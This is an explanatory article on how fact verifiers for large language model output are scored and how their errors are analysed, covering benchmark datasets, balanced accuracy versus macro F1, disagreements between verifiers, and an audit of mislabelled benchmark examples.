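# Fact verifiers for large language models: how their errors are analysed and what the analysis shows

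## What a fact verifier does and how it is scored

A fact verifier is a model that takes a claim and a body of evidence and judges whether the evidence supports the claim. The claim is usually a sentence, or part of one, that a large language model has written. Language models mix accurate statements with invented ones, an error researchers call hallucination, and having people tell them apart is slow and expensive. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid about four dollars to have one short biography checked. A verifier does the same job for a small fraction of that cost.

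Fact verifiers make mistakes, and so do the people who label the examples used to score them. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) ran 13 verifiers on examples from 14 datasets and judged roughly 16% of the examples ambiguous or mislabelled, enough to change the verifiers' ranking. A single score is therefore weaker evidence about a verifier than it appears, and interpreting it properly starts with understanding the task.

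In *MiniCheck* (2024), which presents a verifier of the same name, Tang, Laban and Durrett write the task as a function:

$$M(D, c) \in \{0, 1\}$$

Here $D$ is a document, $c$ is a claim, 1 means supported and 0 means unsupported. Trained verifiers usually produce a score between 0 and 1, and a threshold (0.5 unless tuned) turns the score into a verdict. If a claim comes with several documents, the verifier checks it against each one, and the claim passes if at least one document supports it. A claim that takes one fact from each of two documents would fail under that rule unless the user first joins the documents.

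Min and colleagues define "supported" relative to a source that the user has chosen to trust. A true claim that Wikipedia omits is therefore unsupported by Wikipedia, and a false claim that the evidence repeats is supported. "Unsupported" covers both claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that it does not address. Some researchers separate the two, as in *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), which uses the verdicts "Support", "Contradict" and "Not Enough Evidence". Seo and colleagues combine the last two, as does most work on checking model output.

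### One answer from start to finish

*MiniCheck* illustrates the whole process with a one-sentence summary of a broadcast interview. In the transcript, a speaker named Lin says that some airlines will blame factors outside their control, such as weather and labour problems. Another speaker, Trippler, agrees about weather but not labour. According to the language model's summary, airlines argue that both are beyond their control, and experts disagree.

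A splitting step breaks this sentence into four claims. Airlines argue that weather is beyond their control; airlines argue the same about labour problems; experts disagree about weather; experts disagree about labour. The evidence is already at hand, since the summary has to agree with the transcript and nothing else. Checked against it, the claim that experts disagree about weather fails and the other three pass. (A stricter reader might balk at "experts", since only one of them disagrees in the lines quoted.)

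What remains is to turn four verdicts into a score for the answer. The FActScore rule takes the share of claims that pass. For an answer $y$ that splits into a set of claims $A_y$, with a knowledge source $C$,

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

which gives 3/4, or 75%. A stricter rule, which Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, apply to whole answers, accepts an answer only if every claim in it passes, and the airline summary then fails outright. The choice matters a good deal in practice. In one set of interview summaries that Godbole and Jia examined, human labels marked 19% of a model's sentences as unsupported, yet 49% of its summaries contained at least one such sentence.

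These steps can vary with the kind of answer. Many sentences, such as advice or opinion, contain nothing checkable, so *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only the verifiable claims. Each claim must also make sense alone, with pronouns replaced by names, and must add nothing to the original sentence. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) lists these requirements and a harder one, that claims should be the size the particular verifier handles best. There is no agreed size. On the paper's test material, the FActScore splitting prompt produced 22.9 claims on average, a rival method 1.7 and the paper's own method 8.1. The percentage of supported claims therefore depends partly on how the answer was split.

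When an answer comes without a source document, VeriScore, the method of Song and colleagues, looks for evidence by sending each claim to Google as a search query. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), a typical answer of 14 sentences yields 23 claims, so VeriScore needs 14 calls to extract them, 23 searches and 23 verdicts, which take about 100 seconds in total. If the score were only the share of claims that are supported, a model could score well by writing very little. VeriScore therefore combines that share with a measure of coverage, which compares the number of supported claims with the number that a good answer in that domain would contain. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) sets that target at the median number of supported claims across all the models under test.

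### Trained models, prompted models and agents

MiniCheck is the standard example of a small model trained for fact verification. The best version in the original paper has 770 million parameters and was trained on 35,000 examples, some of them built from synthetic documents. It scored within a point of GPT-4, the strongest verifier its developers tested at the time. Checking their whole test set of about 13,000 claims cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4. Seo and colleagues and several other groups test a later version with seven billion parameters, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. These models return only a score, so a user who disagrees with a verdict can't check the reasons for it. *ThinknCheck* (2026) addresses this with a small trained verifier that writes a short rationale before its verdict.

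The alternative to training a verifier is to give a general language model the claim, the evidence and instructions. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) cites studies that used GPT, Llama, Qwen and Gemini models in this way, mostly with instructions alone (zero-shot prompting) or with a few worked examples added (few-shot prompting). *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* uses a typical prompt, which instructs the model to use only the supplied evidence and to pay attention to numbers, units, comparisons and qualifiers such as "approximately". The model may still use outside knowledge, because a prompt cannot remove what it learned in training.

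Agents also control the search. In the simplest design, which *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tests, the model reads some initial evidence and either gives a verdict or requests another search. It requested one for 25% of the claims in one dataset and 31% in another. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EAVer*, trained a model to check all the claims in an answer together. In one run shown in the paper, the agent extracts five claims and sorts them into two groups by the person or thing they concern. It is confident about one group and gives those verdicts without searching. For the other, it runs two searches, writes a brief note on the results, and uses the note to check every claim in the group. The best version of EAVer averages about three searches per answer, while pipelines with a fixed sequence of steps need between 16 and 107. Part of the reduction comes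 from judging some claims from the model's memory, without retrieved evidence, which stretches the definition of a verifier given above. Agents suit longer texts too. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, built one for the long reports that AI research assistants write, arguing that most existing verifiers target simple, self-contained facts.

The most common use of a verifier is to measure how factual a language model is. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues) describes a public ranking that has tracked models' hallucination rates since 2023 with a trained verifier called HHEM. Verifiers also help to filter answers before a user sees them. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a language model labels the claims in a calibration set, and the system uses those labels to set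 the cut-off below which it drops claims from new answers. Developers also use verdicts in training, as rewards or to build training data. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses the same three-step pipeline, with different verification prompts, both to prepare training text and to grade the trained models. If both prompts miss the same kind of error, the models could learn it and the grading could fail to detect it.

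### The datasets

Most of the research grades verifiers on LLM-AggreFact, which the MiniCheck team assembled from earlier datasets. Each entry has one or more documents, a claim and a human label. The MiniCheck paper used ten datasets, and the team later added RAGTruth, according to the benchmark's web page, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*.

| Dataset | Claims, and what people checked them against | Unsupported claims in the original test set |
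|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries, against the article | 10% |
| AggreFact-XSum | Shorter news summaries, against the article | 49% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | Summaries of broadcast interviews, against the transcript | 24% |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | Summaries of city council meetings, against the transcript | 19% |
| ClaimVerify | Sentences from AI search engines, against the pages they cite | 27% |
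| ExpertQA | Answers to specialists' questions from 32 fields, against cited or retrieved documents | 20% |
| LFQA | Long answers to everyday questions, against supplied documents | 41% |
| Wice | Sentences from Wikipedia, against the pages they cite | 69% |
| FactCheck-GPT | Single facts from ChatGPT's answers, against retrieved documents | 76% |
| Reveal | Steps in a model's reasoning, against Wikipedia paragraphs | 77% |
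| RAGTruth | Summaries, answers and business descriptions, against the source material | Added later |

The uniform format hides some differences between the datasets. In AggreFact-CNN a claim is an entire summary of about three sentences, while in FactCheck-GPT it is one small fact. Several source datasets had a middle label for partly supported claims, which the benchmark counts as unsupported. Of the ten original datasets, only Wice has claims written by people.

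LLM-AggreFact is also fairly easy in one respect. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) finds that most of its claims require a verifier only to locate the relevant passage and match it, and that few require it to combine several sentences or reason about numbers. Seo and colleagues had already added three datasets to widen the range:

- SciFact tests the checking of scientific claims.
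- Hover tests multi-hop claims, which a verifier can settle only by combining several pieces of evidence.
- CoverBench tests claims whose evidence comes in complex formats.

From all 14 they drew a sample of 1,749 examples, with supported and unsupported claims in almost equal numbers.

### Four measures from one table

As a made-up example, suppose a verifier has checked 100 claims. Human annotators labelled 80 of them as supported and 20 as unsupported, the same mix as in ExpertQA.

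| | Verdict: supported | Verdict: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label: supported | 76 (true positives, TP) | 4 (false negatives, FN) | 80 |
| Label: unsupported | 12 (false positives, FP) | 8 (true negatives, TN) | 20 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of supported claims that the verifier marks as supported, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of unsupported claims that it marks as unsupported. Balanced accuracy is their average. For each verdict, precision is how often the verdict is correct when the verifier gives it, recall is how often the verifier gives it when it is correct, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Macro F1 averages the F1 of "supported" and the F1 of "unsupported", weighting them equally regardless of how common each verdict is.

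| Measure | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | $TP/(TP+FN)$ | 76/80 = 95% |
| TNR | $TN/(TN+FP)$ | 8/20 = 40% |
| Balanced accuracy | $(TPR+TNR)/2$ | 67.5% |
| F1, supported | $2TP/(2TP+FP+FN)$ | 152/168 = 90.5% |
| F1, unsupported | $2TN/(2TN+FP+FN)$ | 16/32 = 50% |
| Macro F1 | average of the two F1 scores | 70.2% |

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that match the labels, is 84% for the same table, but a program that marked every claim as supported without looking at the evidence would reach 80%. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing, and its macro F1 about 44%. Accuracy is misleading here because four-fifths of the claims are supported, and people use a verifier to find the unsupported ones.

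This problem occurs with real verifiers. Godbole and Jia report error rates on the development set of AggreFact-CNN, where 13% of claims are unsupported. AlignScore, an older trained verifier, had a TPR of 98.5% and a TNR of 6.8%, giving an accuracy of about 87%, no better than approving everything. The 770-million-parameter MiniCheck had a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 41%, giving an accuracy of about 84%. Accuracy therefore ranks AlignScore higher, even though it caught only 7% of the unsupported claims and MiniCheck caught 41%. Balanced accuracy ranks MiniCheck higher, at 65% to AlignScore's 53%.

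Researchers disagree about which of the two better measures to prefer. LLM-AggreFact ranks verifiers by balanced accuracy, averaged over the datasets, while Seo and colleagues use macro F1. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, object that macro F1 still changes with the mix of supported and unsupported claims. If the invented verifier is given 100 of each and keeps the same TPR and TNR, its macro F1 drops from 70.2% to 64.8%, while its balanced accuracy stays at 67.5%. This matters little in the roughly even sample that Seo and colleagues use, but it matters more when comparing macro F1 across datasets whose share of unsupported claims ranges from 10% to 77%.

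Their other argument concerns what happens when people use verdicts to compare language models. If a share $x$ of a model's claims is really supported, the verifier will report

$$y = TPR \cdot x + (1 - TNR)(1 - x)$$

so a true gap between two models shrinks by the factor $TPR + TNR - 1$, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. For the invented verifier that factor is 0.35. Two models with 90% and 70% of their claims supported would come out at 91.5% and 84.5%, a gap of 7 points where the real one is 20. Balanced accuracy therefore tracks how well a verifier can tell models apart. In 100,000 simulated comparisons, Collot and colleagues found that it selected the best of three judges 75% of the time, against 71% for macro F1 and 68% for accuracy.

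Macro F1 has the advantage of including precision, which matters to a person who has to read every claim the verifier flags. In the table of 100 claims, 8 of the 12 flagged claims are really unsupported; with the even mix, 40 of 45 would be. Balanced accuracy is the same in both cases, although a larger share of the flags is wrong in the first. Zheng and colleagues choose macro F1 because supported claims dominate their data, and they report the false support rate (1 − TNR) next to it. The invented verifier has a false support rate of 60%. For EAVer's best version, the rate was still 36% on FaStFact-Bench, a human-labelled test set.

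## Breaking a headline score into kinds of error

Balanced accuracy is the average of a verifier's true positive rate (TPR) and true negative rate (TNR), so the first step in an error analysis is to report the two rates separately for each dataset. The second is to compare the claims the verifier flags as unsupported with those another verifier flags. The last is to compare, for each language model under test, the share of claims the verifier flags as unsupported with the share that human annotators labelled unsupported.

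Godbole and Jia made all of these measurements in January 2025 on five verifiers: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and two smaller MiniCheck models, built on Flan-T5 and RoBERTa. They used the validation set of LLM-AggreFact and split RAGTruth into its four parts, for a total of 14 datasets. The models are now old, but the comparison is still the fullest of its kind.

GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B are useful to compare because their headline scores are too close to rank them. The paper's text gives average balanced accuracies of 77.4% for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and 76.2% for GPT-4-turbo. The scores in its table of results by dataset average 76.7% for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B and 76.9% for GPT-4-turbo, which reverses the order.

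### Two rates behind one score

For each of the two verifiers, TPR and TNR differ by more than 20 points on 7 of the 14 datasets. The table shows six of these 14 datasets, with rates calculated from the error rates that Godbole and Jia publish.

| Dataset | GPT-4-turbo: TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B: TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 97.8% | 28.8% | 63.3% | 94.0% | 30.5% | 62.3% |
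| TofuEval-MediaSum | 96.3% | 40.7% | 68.5% | 91.6% | 52.5% | 72.1% |
| ClaimVerify | 92.9% | 53.3% | 73.1% | 90.1% | 64.0% | 77.1% |
| RAGTruth (Yelp) | 92.6% | 76.9% | 84.7% | 80.8% | 82.4% | 81.6% |
| FactCheck-GPT | 74.4% | 85.5% | 80.0% | 64.7% | 90.7% | 77.7% |
| ExpertQA | 68.5% | 53.1% | 60.8% | 53.2% | 66.8% | 60.0% |

In most cases where accuracy on supported and unsupported claims differs widely, the verifiers pass supported claims reliably but miss many unsupported ones, partly because they rely on word overlap between claim and document. The one large gap in the other direction is for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on FactCheck-GPT, where it rejects more than a third of the supported claims. The same model rejects 6% of supported claims in AggreFact-CNN and 47% in ExpertQA, so its error rates on one dataset don't reliably predict its rates on another.

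On ExpertQA, the two verifiers have almost the same balanced accuracy but nearly opposite rates. Suppose a language model has written 1,000 claims, of which 100 are unsupported. One verifier has GPT-4-turbo's rates on ExpertQA, rounded to a TPR of 68% and a TNR of 53%. The other has those rates reversed, so both have a balanced accuracy of 60.5%.

| | TPR 68%, TNR 53% | TPR 53%, TNR 68% |
|---|---|---|
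| Unsupported claims flagged, out of 100 | 53 | 68 |
| Supported claims flagged by mistake, out of 900 | 288 | 423 |
| Total flags | 341 | 491 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15.5% | 13.8% |
| Unsupported claims that get through | 47 | 32 |

The second verifier catches 15 more unsupported claims and raises 135 more false alarms, or nine for each extra catch. If a reviewer needs two minutes per flag, the 150 additional flags take five hours, or 20 minutes for each extra error found. That could be worthwhile for a drug leaflet but not for a film summary.

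Neither verifier is much use here. Flagging claims at random would be right 10% of the time. When unsupported claims are this rare, most flags fall on the 900 supported ones even at a moderate false alarm rate, and better verifiers have the same problem when errors are rarer still. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests language models at spotting invented citations, calculates what share of flags would be right if 2% of citations were invented. The share is about one in six for the most precise model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and between one in 35 and one in 39 for the open-weight models that raise the most false alarms.

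### Whether two verifiers flag the same claims

Two verifiers could have identical error rates and still err on different claims. Godbole and Jia tested for this by dividing the number of claims that both verifiers flagged by the number that at least one flagged (the intersection over union). For GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, the result was below 50% on 5 of the 14 datasets and below 65% on 9.

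If two verifiers flag 90 claims each and have 60 in common, two-thirds of each list is shared, but the score is only 50% because the union contains 120 claims. For lists of equal length, a score under half therefore means that less than two-thirds of each list appears on the other. That is still a lot of disagreement between two verifiers that would rank about equally on a leaderboard. A developer who reads the flagged claims to learn what a language model gets wrong would see a different set of errors depending on the verifier.

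Overlap was worse on the nine datasets where fewer than a quarter of the claims are unsupported. Some of this follows from the rarity of unsupported claims alone. Two verifiers that each have a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70%, and whose mistakes are independent, would each flag 400 of 1,000 claims if half were unsupported. They would share 250 flags, for an overlap of 45%. If only 100 claims were unsupported, each would flag 160 and they would share 58, for an overlap of 22%. The verifiers would be no worse, but false alarms, which mostly fall on different claims, would outnumber correct flags. Overlap scores are therefore hard to compare across datasets with different shares of unsupported claims, and a low score is weaker evidence about the verifiers when unsupported claims are rare.

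Both verifiers read the same documents, so differences in search results cannot explain their disagreement. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) reports a more recent example, in which ten models given identical evidence ranged from 48% to 72% in accuracy on AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims checked against web pages.

### Misjudging how often a system is wrong

A user who wants only a language model's overall error rate might hope that the verifier's mistakes cancel out over a few hundred claims. Sometimes they do. If $q$ is the real share of unsupported claims, rearranging the previous section's formula gives the error in the reported share:

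$$\text{reported} - \text{real} = (1 - TPR)(1 - q) - (1 - TNR)\,q$$

The first term is the false alarms and the second is the misses. When they are equal, the estimate is exactly right, even if many individual verdicts are wrong. On TofuEval-MeetingBank, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B misses 36% of the unsupported sentences, yet its estimate for each of the six summarising models is within about four points of the human figure.

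The two terms differ on TofuEval-MediaSum, the set of interview summaries. GPT-4-turbo and the RoBERTa version of MiniCheck have almost the same balanced accuracy on it, 68.5% and 68.8%. Human annotators marked about a fifth of the sentences as unsupported. With the two verifiers' measured rates, the formula predicts that GPT-4-turbo will underestimate this share by almost 9 points and MiniCheck will overestimate it by about 13. Averaged over the six summarising models, the errors that Godbole and Jia measured are close to these predictions.

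Whole answers tend to make this worse, because small differences in the sentence rate add up under the strict rule. The following figures are for the model whose interview summaries were an example in the previous section.

| | Human labels | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-3.5-turbo | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | MiniCheck (Flan-T5) | MiniCheck (RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported sentences | 19.2% | 6.3% | 13.7% | 15.7% | 24.8% | 31.4% |
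| Summaries with at least one | 49.0% | 19.2% | 37.5% | 40.4% | 64.4% | 78.8% |

GPT-4-turbo underestimates the error rate by 13 points for sentences and 30 points for summaries. A rough calculation explains most of the increase. If every summary had three sentences and errors occurred independently, a sentence error rate of 19.2% would give a summary error rate of $1 - 0.808^3$, or 47%, and a sentence error rate of 6.3% would give 18%, a gap of 29 points.

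The growth stops when answers are long or very unreliable, because nearly every answer then contains an unsupported claim and nearly every verifier flags something in it. In LFQA, all of the answers that GPT-3 wrote without documents fail according to the human labels. GPT-4-turbo also fails all of them, although it underestimates the share of unsupported sentences by 16 percentage points. A verifier can also fail an answer for the wrong reason, by missing an unsupported sentence and flagging a supported one, and comparing rates won't reveal this.

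Wrong estimates also affect decisions about benchmarks. A benchmark is worth keeping while even the best model makes errors on it, and Godbole and Jia call that model's error rate the headroom. On the interview summaries, the headroom is 18.6% based on the human labels, 6.3% based on GPT-4-turbo's and 29.7% based on the RoBERTa MiniCheck's. Someone relying on the GPT-4-turbo estimate might conclude that the task is nearly solved.

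### Getting the order of systems wrong

Godbole and Jia's data show that a verifier's TPR and TNR can vary with the model it checks, so a verifier may rank models in the wrong order. The order would be right if the verifier overstated every model's error rate by the same amount, or if it only shrank the gap between two models, as in the previous section's formula for comparing them. Both of these cases assume that the verifier has the same TPR and TNR for every model.

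In RAGTruth's answers to search questions, human annotators labelled 0.6% of GPT-4's sentences and 3.6% of Llama-2-70B's as unsupported. GPT-4-turbo, used as the verifier, flagged 3.2% and 21.0%. The real gap of 3 points grew to nearly 18, although under the formula it should have shrunk. The verifier must be raising false alarms far more often on Llama's sentences than on GPT-4's.

ExpertQA includes two systems that both use GPT-4. One retrieves passages before answering, and the other looks for evidence afterwards. By the human labels, they are about equally reliable, with 20.3% of the first system's sentences unsupported and 22.1% of the second's. With GPT-4-turbo as the verifier, the rates are 9.8% and 52.8%. A developer who relied on those rates would conclude that retrieving first cuts unsupported sentences by four-fifths.

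To count such mistakes, Godbole and Jia took every pair of systems in the eight datasets that have six systems each. They tested each pair for a significant difference, first using the human labels and then using the verifier's verdicts. A pair counts as wrongly ordered if the difference is significant in only one test, or significant in both but in opposite directions. GPT-4-turbo got 26% of pairs wrong on average. The paper's text gives 20% for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, although the figures in its tables average closer to 23%.

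Nearly all of these were mistakes about whether a difference exists. The tables show only one true reversal, by the RoBERTa MiniCheck on one pair. "Wrongly ordered" therefore overstates the failure, but a false difference can still mislead. On the interview summaries, the human labels show no significant sentence-level difference between any two models. GPT-4-turbo finds a significant difference in 5 of the 15 pairs, mainly because it reports an error rate of 6.3% for one model and 11% to 13% for the rest. The model with the 6.3% rate is the one in the table above, and it has the highest error rate of the six when people judge whole summaries.

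Kendall's tau, a measure of rank correlation, is 1 when two rankings agree completely, and with six systems each swapped pair lowers it by 0.13. Over six datasets GPT-4-turbo averages 0.84 and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B 0.67, so GPT-4-turbo does clearly better here, although it did slightly worse on significant pairs. AlignScore, the older model that approved nearly everything in AggreFact-CNN, averages 0.71, ahead of Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B despite a balanced accuracy six points lower. Godbole and Jia themselves say that six systems are too few to support strong conclusions. Still, the result weakens Collot and colleagues' argument that balanced accuracy is a good guide to which judge will rank models best. Their argument is sound when a verifier's error rates are stable from one model to the next, which has to be checked.

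### The same test on newer models

In 2026, several companies released "decision models", which choose from a fixed list of answers and return a probability for each, without writing any text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that such models held the top five places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard in mid-November 2026, with averages between 78.5% and 79.5%. Three studies from that autumn give enough detail to repeat parts of the 2025 comparison, and all three find that some verifiers with the same balanced accuracy make different mistakes.

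The clearest result comes from *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models on 2,675 responses from RAGTruth. Three scored within 0.2 points of one another: the decision models Decider, from Perplexity, and Jev, from TypeSafe, and OpenAI's general language model GPT-6 Sol. Human annotators had marked 35% of the responses as containing unsupported or contradicted material. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the published rates.

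| Model | Balanced accuracy | TPR | TNR | Responses flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 82.7% | 96.8% | 68.5% | 26% | 92% |
| Jev | 82.5% | 85.6% | 79.4% | 37% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 71.2% | 94.1% | 52% | 64% |

Two users could check the same responses with verifiers of nearly equal balanced accuracy, and one would report that a quarter of the responses are faulty while the other would report half. GPT-6 Sol misses very few faulty responses. Perplexity's Decider misses almost a third of them but is seldom wrong when it flags a response. Jev has slightly lower balanced accuracy than the other two but gives by far the best estimate of the overall share of responses that are faulty.

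Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, compared Jev with GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims, 45 from each of the 11 LLM-AggreFact datasets. Balanced accuracy was 73.3% for Jev and 73.8% for Astra, a gap smaller than the 0.8-point change between two runs of Jev on the same claims. However, Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims as supported and Astra 14.1%, a difference well outside the noise. The ranking also depends on the measure. Astra leads on balanced accuracy, while Jev leads on plain accuracy and macro F1 because it accepts more claims and 60% of the sample is supported. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* reports that two complete fact-checking systems, the winner and runner-up of a 2025 contest, also change places depending on the dataset and the measure.

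Do Rosario and Atef publish enough detail to calculate the overlap between the two sets of flags. Jev flags 206 claims, Astra flags 249, and both flag 190, which gives an intersection over union of 72%. This is higher than in the 2025 results, but the two are not really comparable, because the 72% pools all 11 datasets and 40% of the claims in the sample are unsupported, which raises overlap for the reason given above.

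Agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence that they are right, because models often make the same mistakes. The two models were both wrong on 66 of the 495 claims, three times as many as if their errors were independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which used Jev and other models to grade writing and similar work against a set of criteria, found that general language models repeated almost all of Jev's most confident errors. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a study of models that choose the better of two chatbot answers, a majority vote of five judges did no better than the best single judge, and the judges tended to disagree with the human vote on the same items. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested a standard statistical method that infers each model's error rate from patterns of agreement, without any labels.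 Because the models shared errors, the method's upper limit on how often two of them would accept the same false claim could be lower than the true rate.

The largest of the three studies has the most obvious commercial interest, since Hobbs and Hinson sell the system they test, GauntletScore. The system puts questions about each claim to two decision models and, unless both confidently accept the claim, to a general language model as well, then combines the answers by a fixed rule. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the two decision models each kept about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones. The general model had a TPR of 79.7% and a TNR of 79.5%, while GauntletScore had 82.5% and 77.5%. All four had balanced accuracies between 77.8% and 80.0%.

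Hobbs and Hinson give separate rates for each dataset in the full test set of 29,320 claims, so the 20-point test can be repeated. The gap between TPR and TNR exceeds 20 points on 4 of the 11 datasets for one decision model, on 5 for the other, and on 4 for GauntletScore. The decision models still do worst on AggreFact-CNN, where they catch 37% and 33% of unsupported summaries, hardly more than GPT-4-turbo did on the validation set. GauntletScore catches 58%, mainly because it checks long summaries one sentence at a time. Its strictness hurts it on Wice, where it accepts 71% of supported claims and the better decision model accepts 88%.

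In all three studies, the general language model is stricter than the decision models it is compared with. In 2025, however, GPT-4-turbo was slightly more lenient on average than Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B. Differences in prompts could account for this change, so it may not reflect a trend in the models. Do Rosario and Atef, for instance, instructed both of their models to reject a claim if any important part of it was missing from the evidence or embellished. Readers still need to look at both rates.

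### What the comparison takes for granted

All of these error rates are calculated on the assumption that the human labels are correct. Godbole and Jia assume that the labels are accurate and have little ambiguity, and they list this as a possible confounder that they leave to later work. Seo and colleagues found ambiguous and mislabelled examples, so the assumption does not fully hold.

The assumption matters more for some findings than for others. Overlap between two verifiers is measured without labels, so relabelling would not change that result. When two verifiers disagree about a claim, either one of them is wrong or the claim has no clear answer. Labelling errors affect TNR the most, particularly when there are few unsupported claims. The AggreFact-CNN test set has 57, so each one that a verifier passes lowers its TNR by almost two points, even if the verifier is right and the label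 is wrong. Labelling errors also affect the estimates for individual systems, since a verifier that corrected the annotators' mistakes would appear to misjudge the error rate.

Verifiers of very different designs have stayed at about 60% on ExpertQA, not far above guessing, while doing much better on other datasets. GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B scored 60.8% and 60.0% on its validation set in January 2025, and the six leading systems on the public leaderboard scored between 59.0% and 60.6% on its test set in November 2026. The verifiers may all share a weakness. The annotators may also have had information that the verifiers are not given, which Godbole and Jia mention as a known source of error in this kind of data. The scores cannot distinguish between these explanations, so someone has to read the claims. Godbole and Jia suggest starting with those on which a strong verifier and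 the human label disagree.

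## Finding out whether the model or the label is wrong

In a disagreement audit, people review the claims on which verifiers and benchmark labels differ. Seo and colleagues ran one on their 1,749 examples and used language models to reduce the reading.

### How the audit worked

Four models first checked every example: o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B. Each wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. At least one model contradicted the label on about 40% of the examples, or roughly 700. The rest kept their labels without further checks.

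Three LLM judges then assessed the rationales. All three were the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, with a different prompt for each criterion:

- Completeness: the verifier has checked every important part of the claim.
- Logical coherence: the reasoning leads to the verdict that the verifier gave.
- Faithfulness: each step of the reasoning is sound and justified.

Each judge scored a rationale 0 or 1, and an example went to human reviewers only if all three judges gave a 1. That left 344 examples, or 19.7% of the sample. The idea is that a careful argument against a label is better evidence that the label is wrong than a careless argument is.

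Five of the paper's authors reviewed these examples, with two people reviewing each one. They saw the document, the claim and the model's rationale, and answered two questions: "Is the model's reasoning about the statement correct?" and "Is there any debatable point in the reasoning?" A simple rule turned their answers into one of three outcomes.

| Is the reasoning correct? | Is anything debatable? | Outcome | Examples |
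|---|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers answer yes | Both answer no | Label error | 117 |
| Both reviewers answer no | Both answer no | Model error | 68 |
| Any other combination of answers | | Ambiguous claim | 159 |

One reviewer's doubt is therefore enough for a claim to count as ambiguous. In the first round, the reviewers agreed on only 52.4% of the examples. Some of the disagreements could have been slips, so the team held a second round before settling the counts above. According to the main text, this round covered 106 examples where the reviewers disagreed about the reasoning but neither saw anything debatable, and 65 where they agreed about the reasoning but only one saw a debatable point. The appendix mentions only the 106 cases and gives 65 as the number of revised annotations. Neither reports agreement after the second round, so it is hard to tell how reliable the final categories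 are.

When a model contradicted the label and all three judges accepted its rationale, both reviewers rejected its reasoning in only one in five cases. Of the reviewed examples, 34% had wrong labels and 46% had ambiguous claims. Seo and colleagues corrected the 117 wrong labels and moved the ambiguous claims into a separate set called GrayFacts.

The decision rule can miss wrong labels. Reviewers were instructed to mark the reasoning as incorrect if it contained a significant flaw, even if they thought the verdict was right. If both did so for a correct verdict, the example counted as a model error and kept its wrong label. Some of the 68 model errors may be of this kind.

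Auditing only 344 examples saved a lot of work. An example took about four minutes to annotate, so if both reviewers spent that long on each one, the audit took them about 46 hours combined. Reviewing the whole sample would have taken 233 hours.

### Which labels changed

Most of the changes affected claims that the original annotators had labelled unsupported. The table gives the number of examples with each label before and after the audit for seven of the datasets and for all 14 combined.

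| Dataset | Supported | Unsupported | Moved to the ambiguous set |
|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 47 → 62 | 47 → 21 | 12 |
| ExpertQA | 50 → 57 | 50 → 29 | 14 |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | 50 → 56 | 50 → 31 | 13 |
| AggreFact-XSum | 50 → 42 | 50 → 49 | 9 |
| CoverBench | 134 → 139 | 131 → 99 | 27 |
| Hover | 150 → 148 | 150 → 133 | 19 |
| SciFact | 45 → 42 | 45 → 47 | 1 |
| All 14 datasets | 876 → 897 | 873 → 693 | 159 |

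Going by the totals, at least 69 of the 117 corrections changed a label from unsupported to supported. The published counts for AggreFact-CNN include one more example after the audit than before.

Wrong or ambiguous labels probably explain part of the verifiers' low scores on ExpertQA and their apparent failure to catch most of the unsupported summaries in AggreFact-CNN. At least 21 of the 50 ExpertQA claims labelled unsupported turned out to be mislabelled or ambiguous, as did at least 26 of 47 in AggreFact-CNN.

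However, the audit was more likely to find wrong "unsupported" labels than wrong "supported" ones. The prompt allowed the four models to count a claim as supported if the document strongly implied it without stating it explicitly. Models with this instruction are more likely to accept a claim that annotators rejected than to reject one that annotators accepted, so reviewers would have seen more of the doubtful "unsupported" labels. A stricter prompt might have produced a different balance of corrections.

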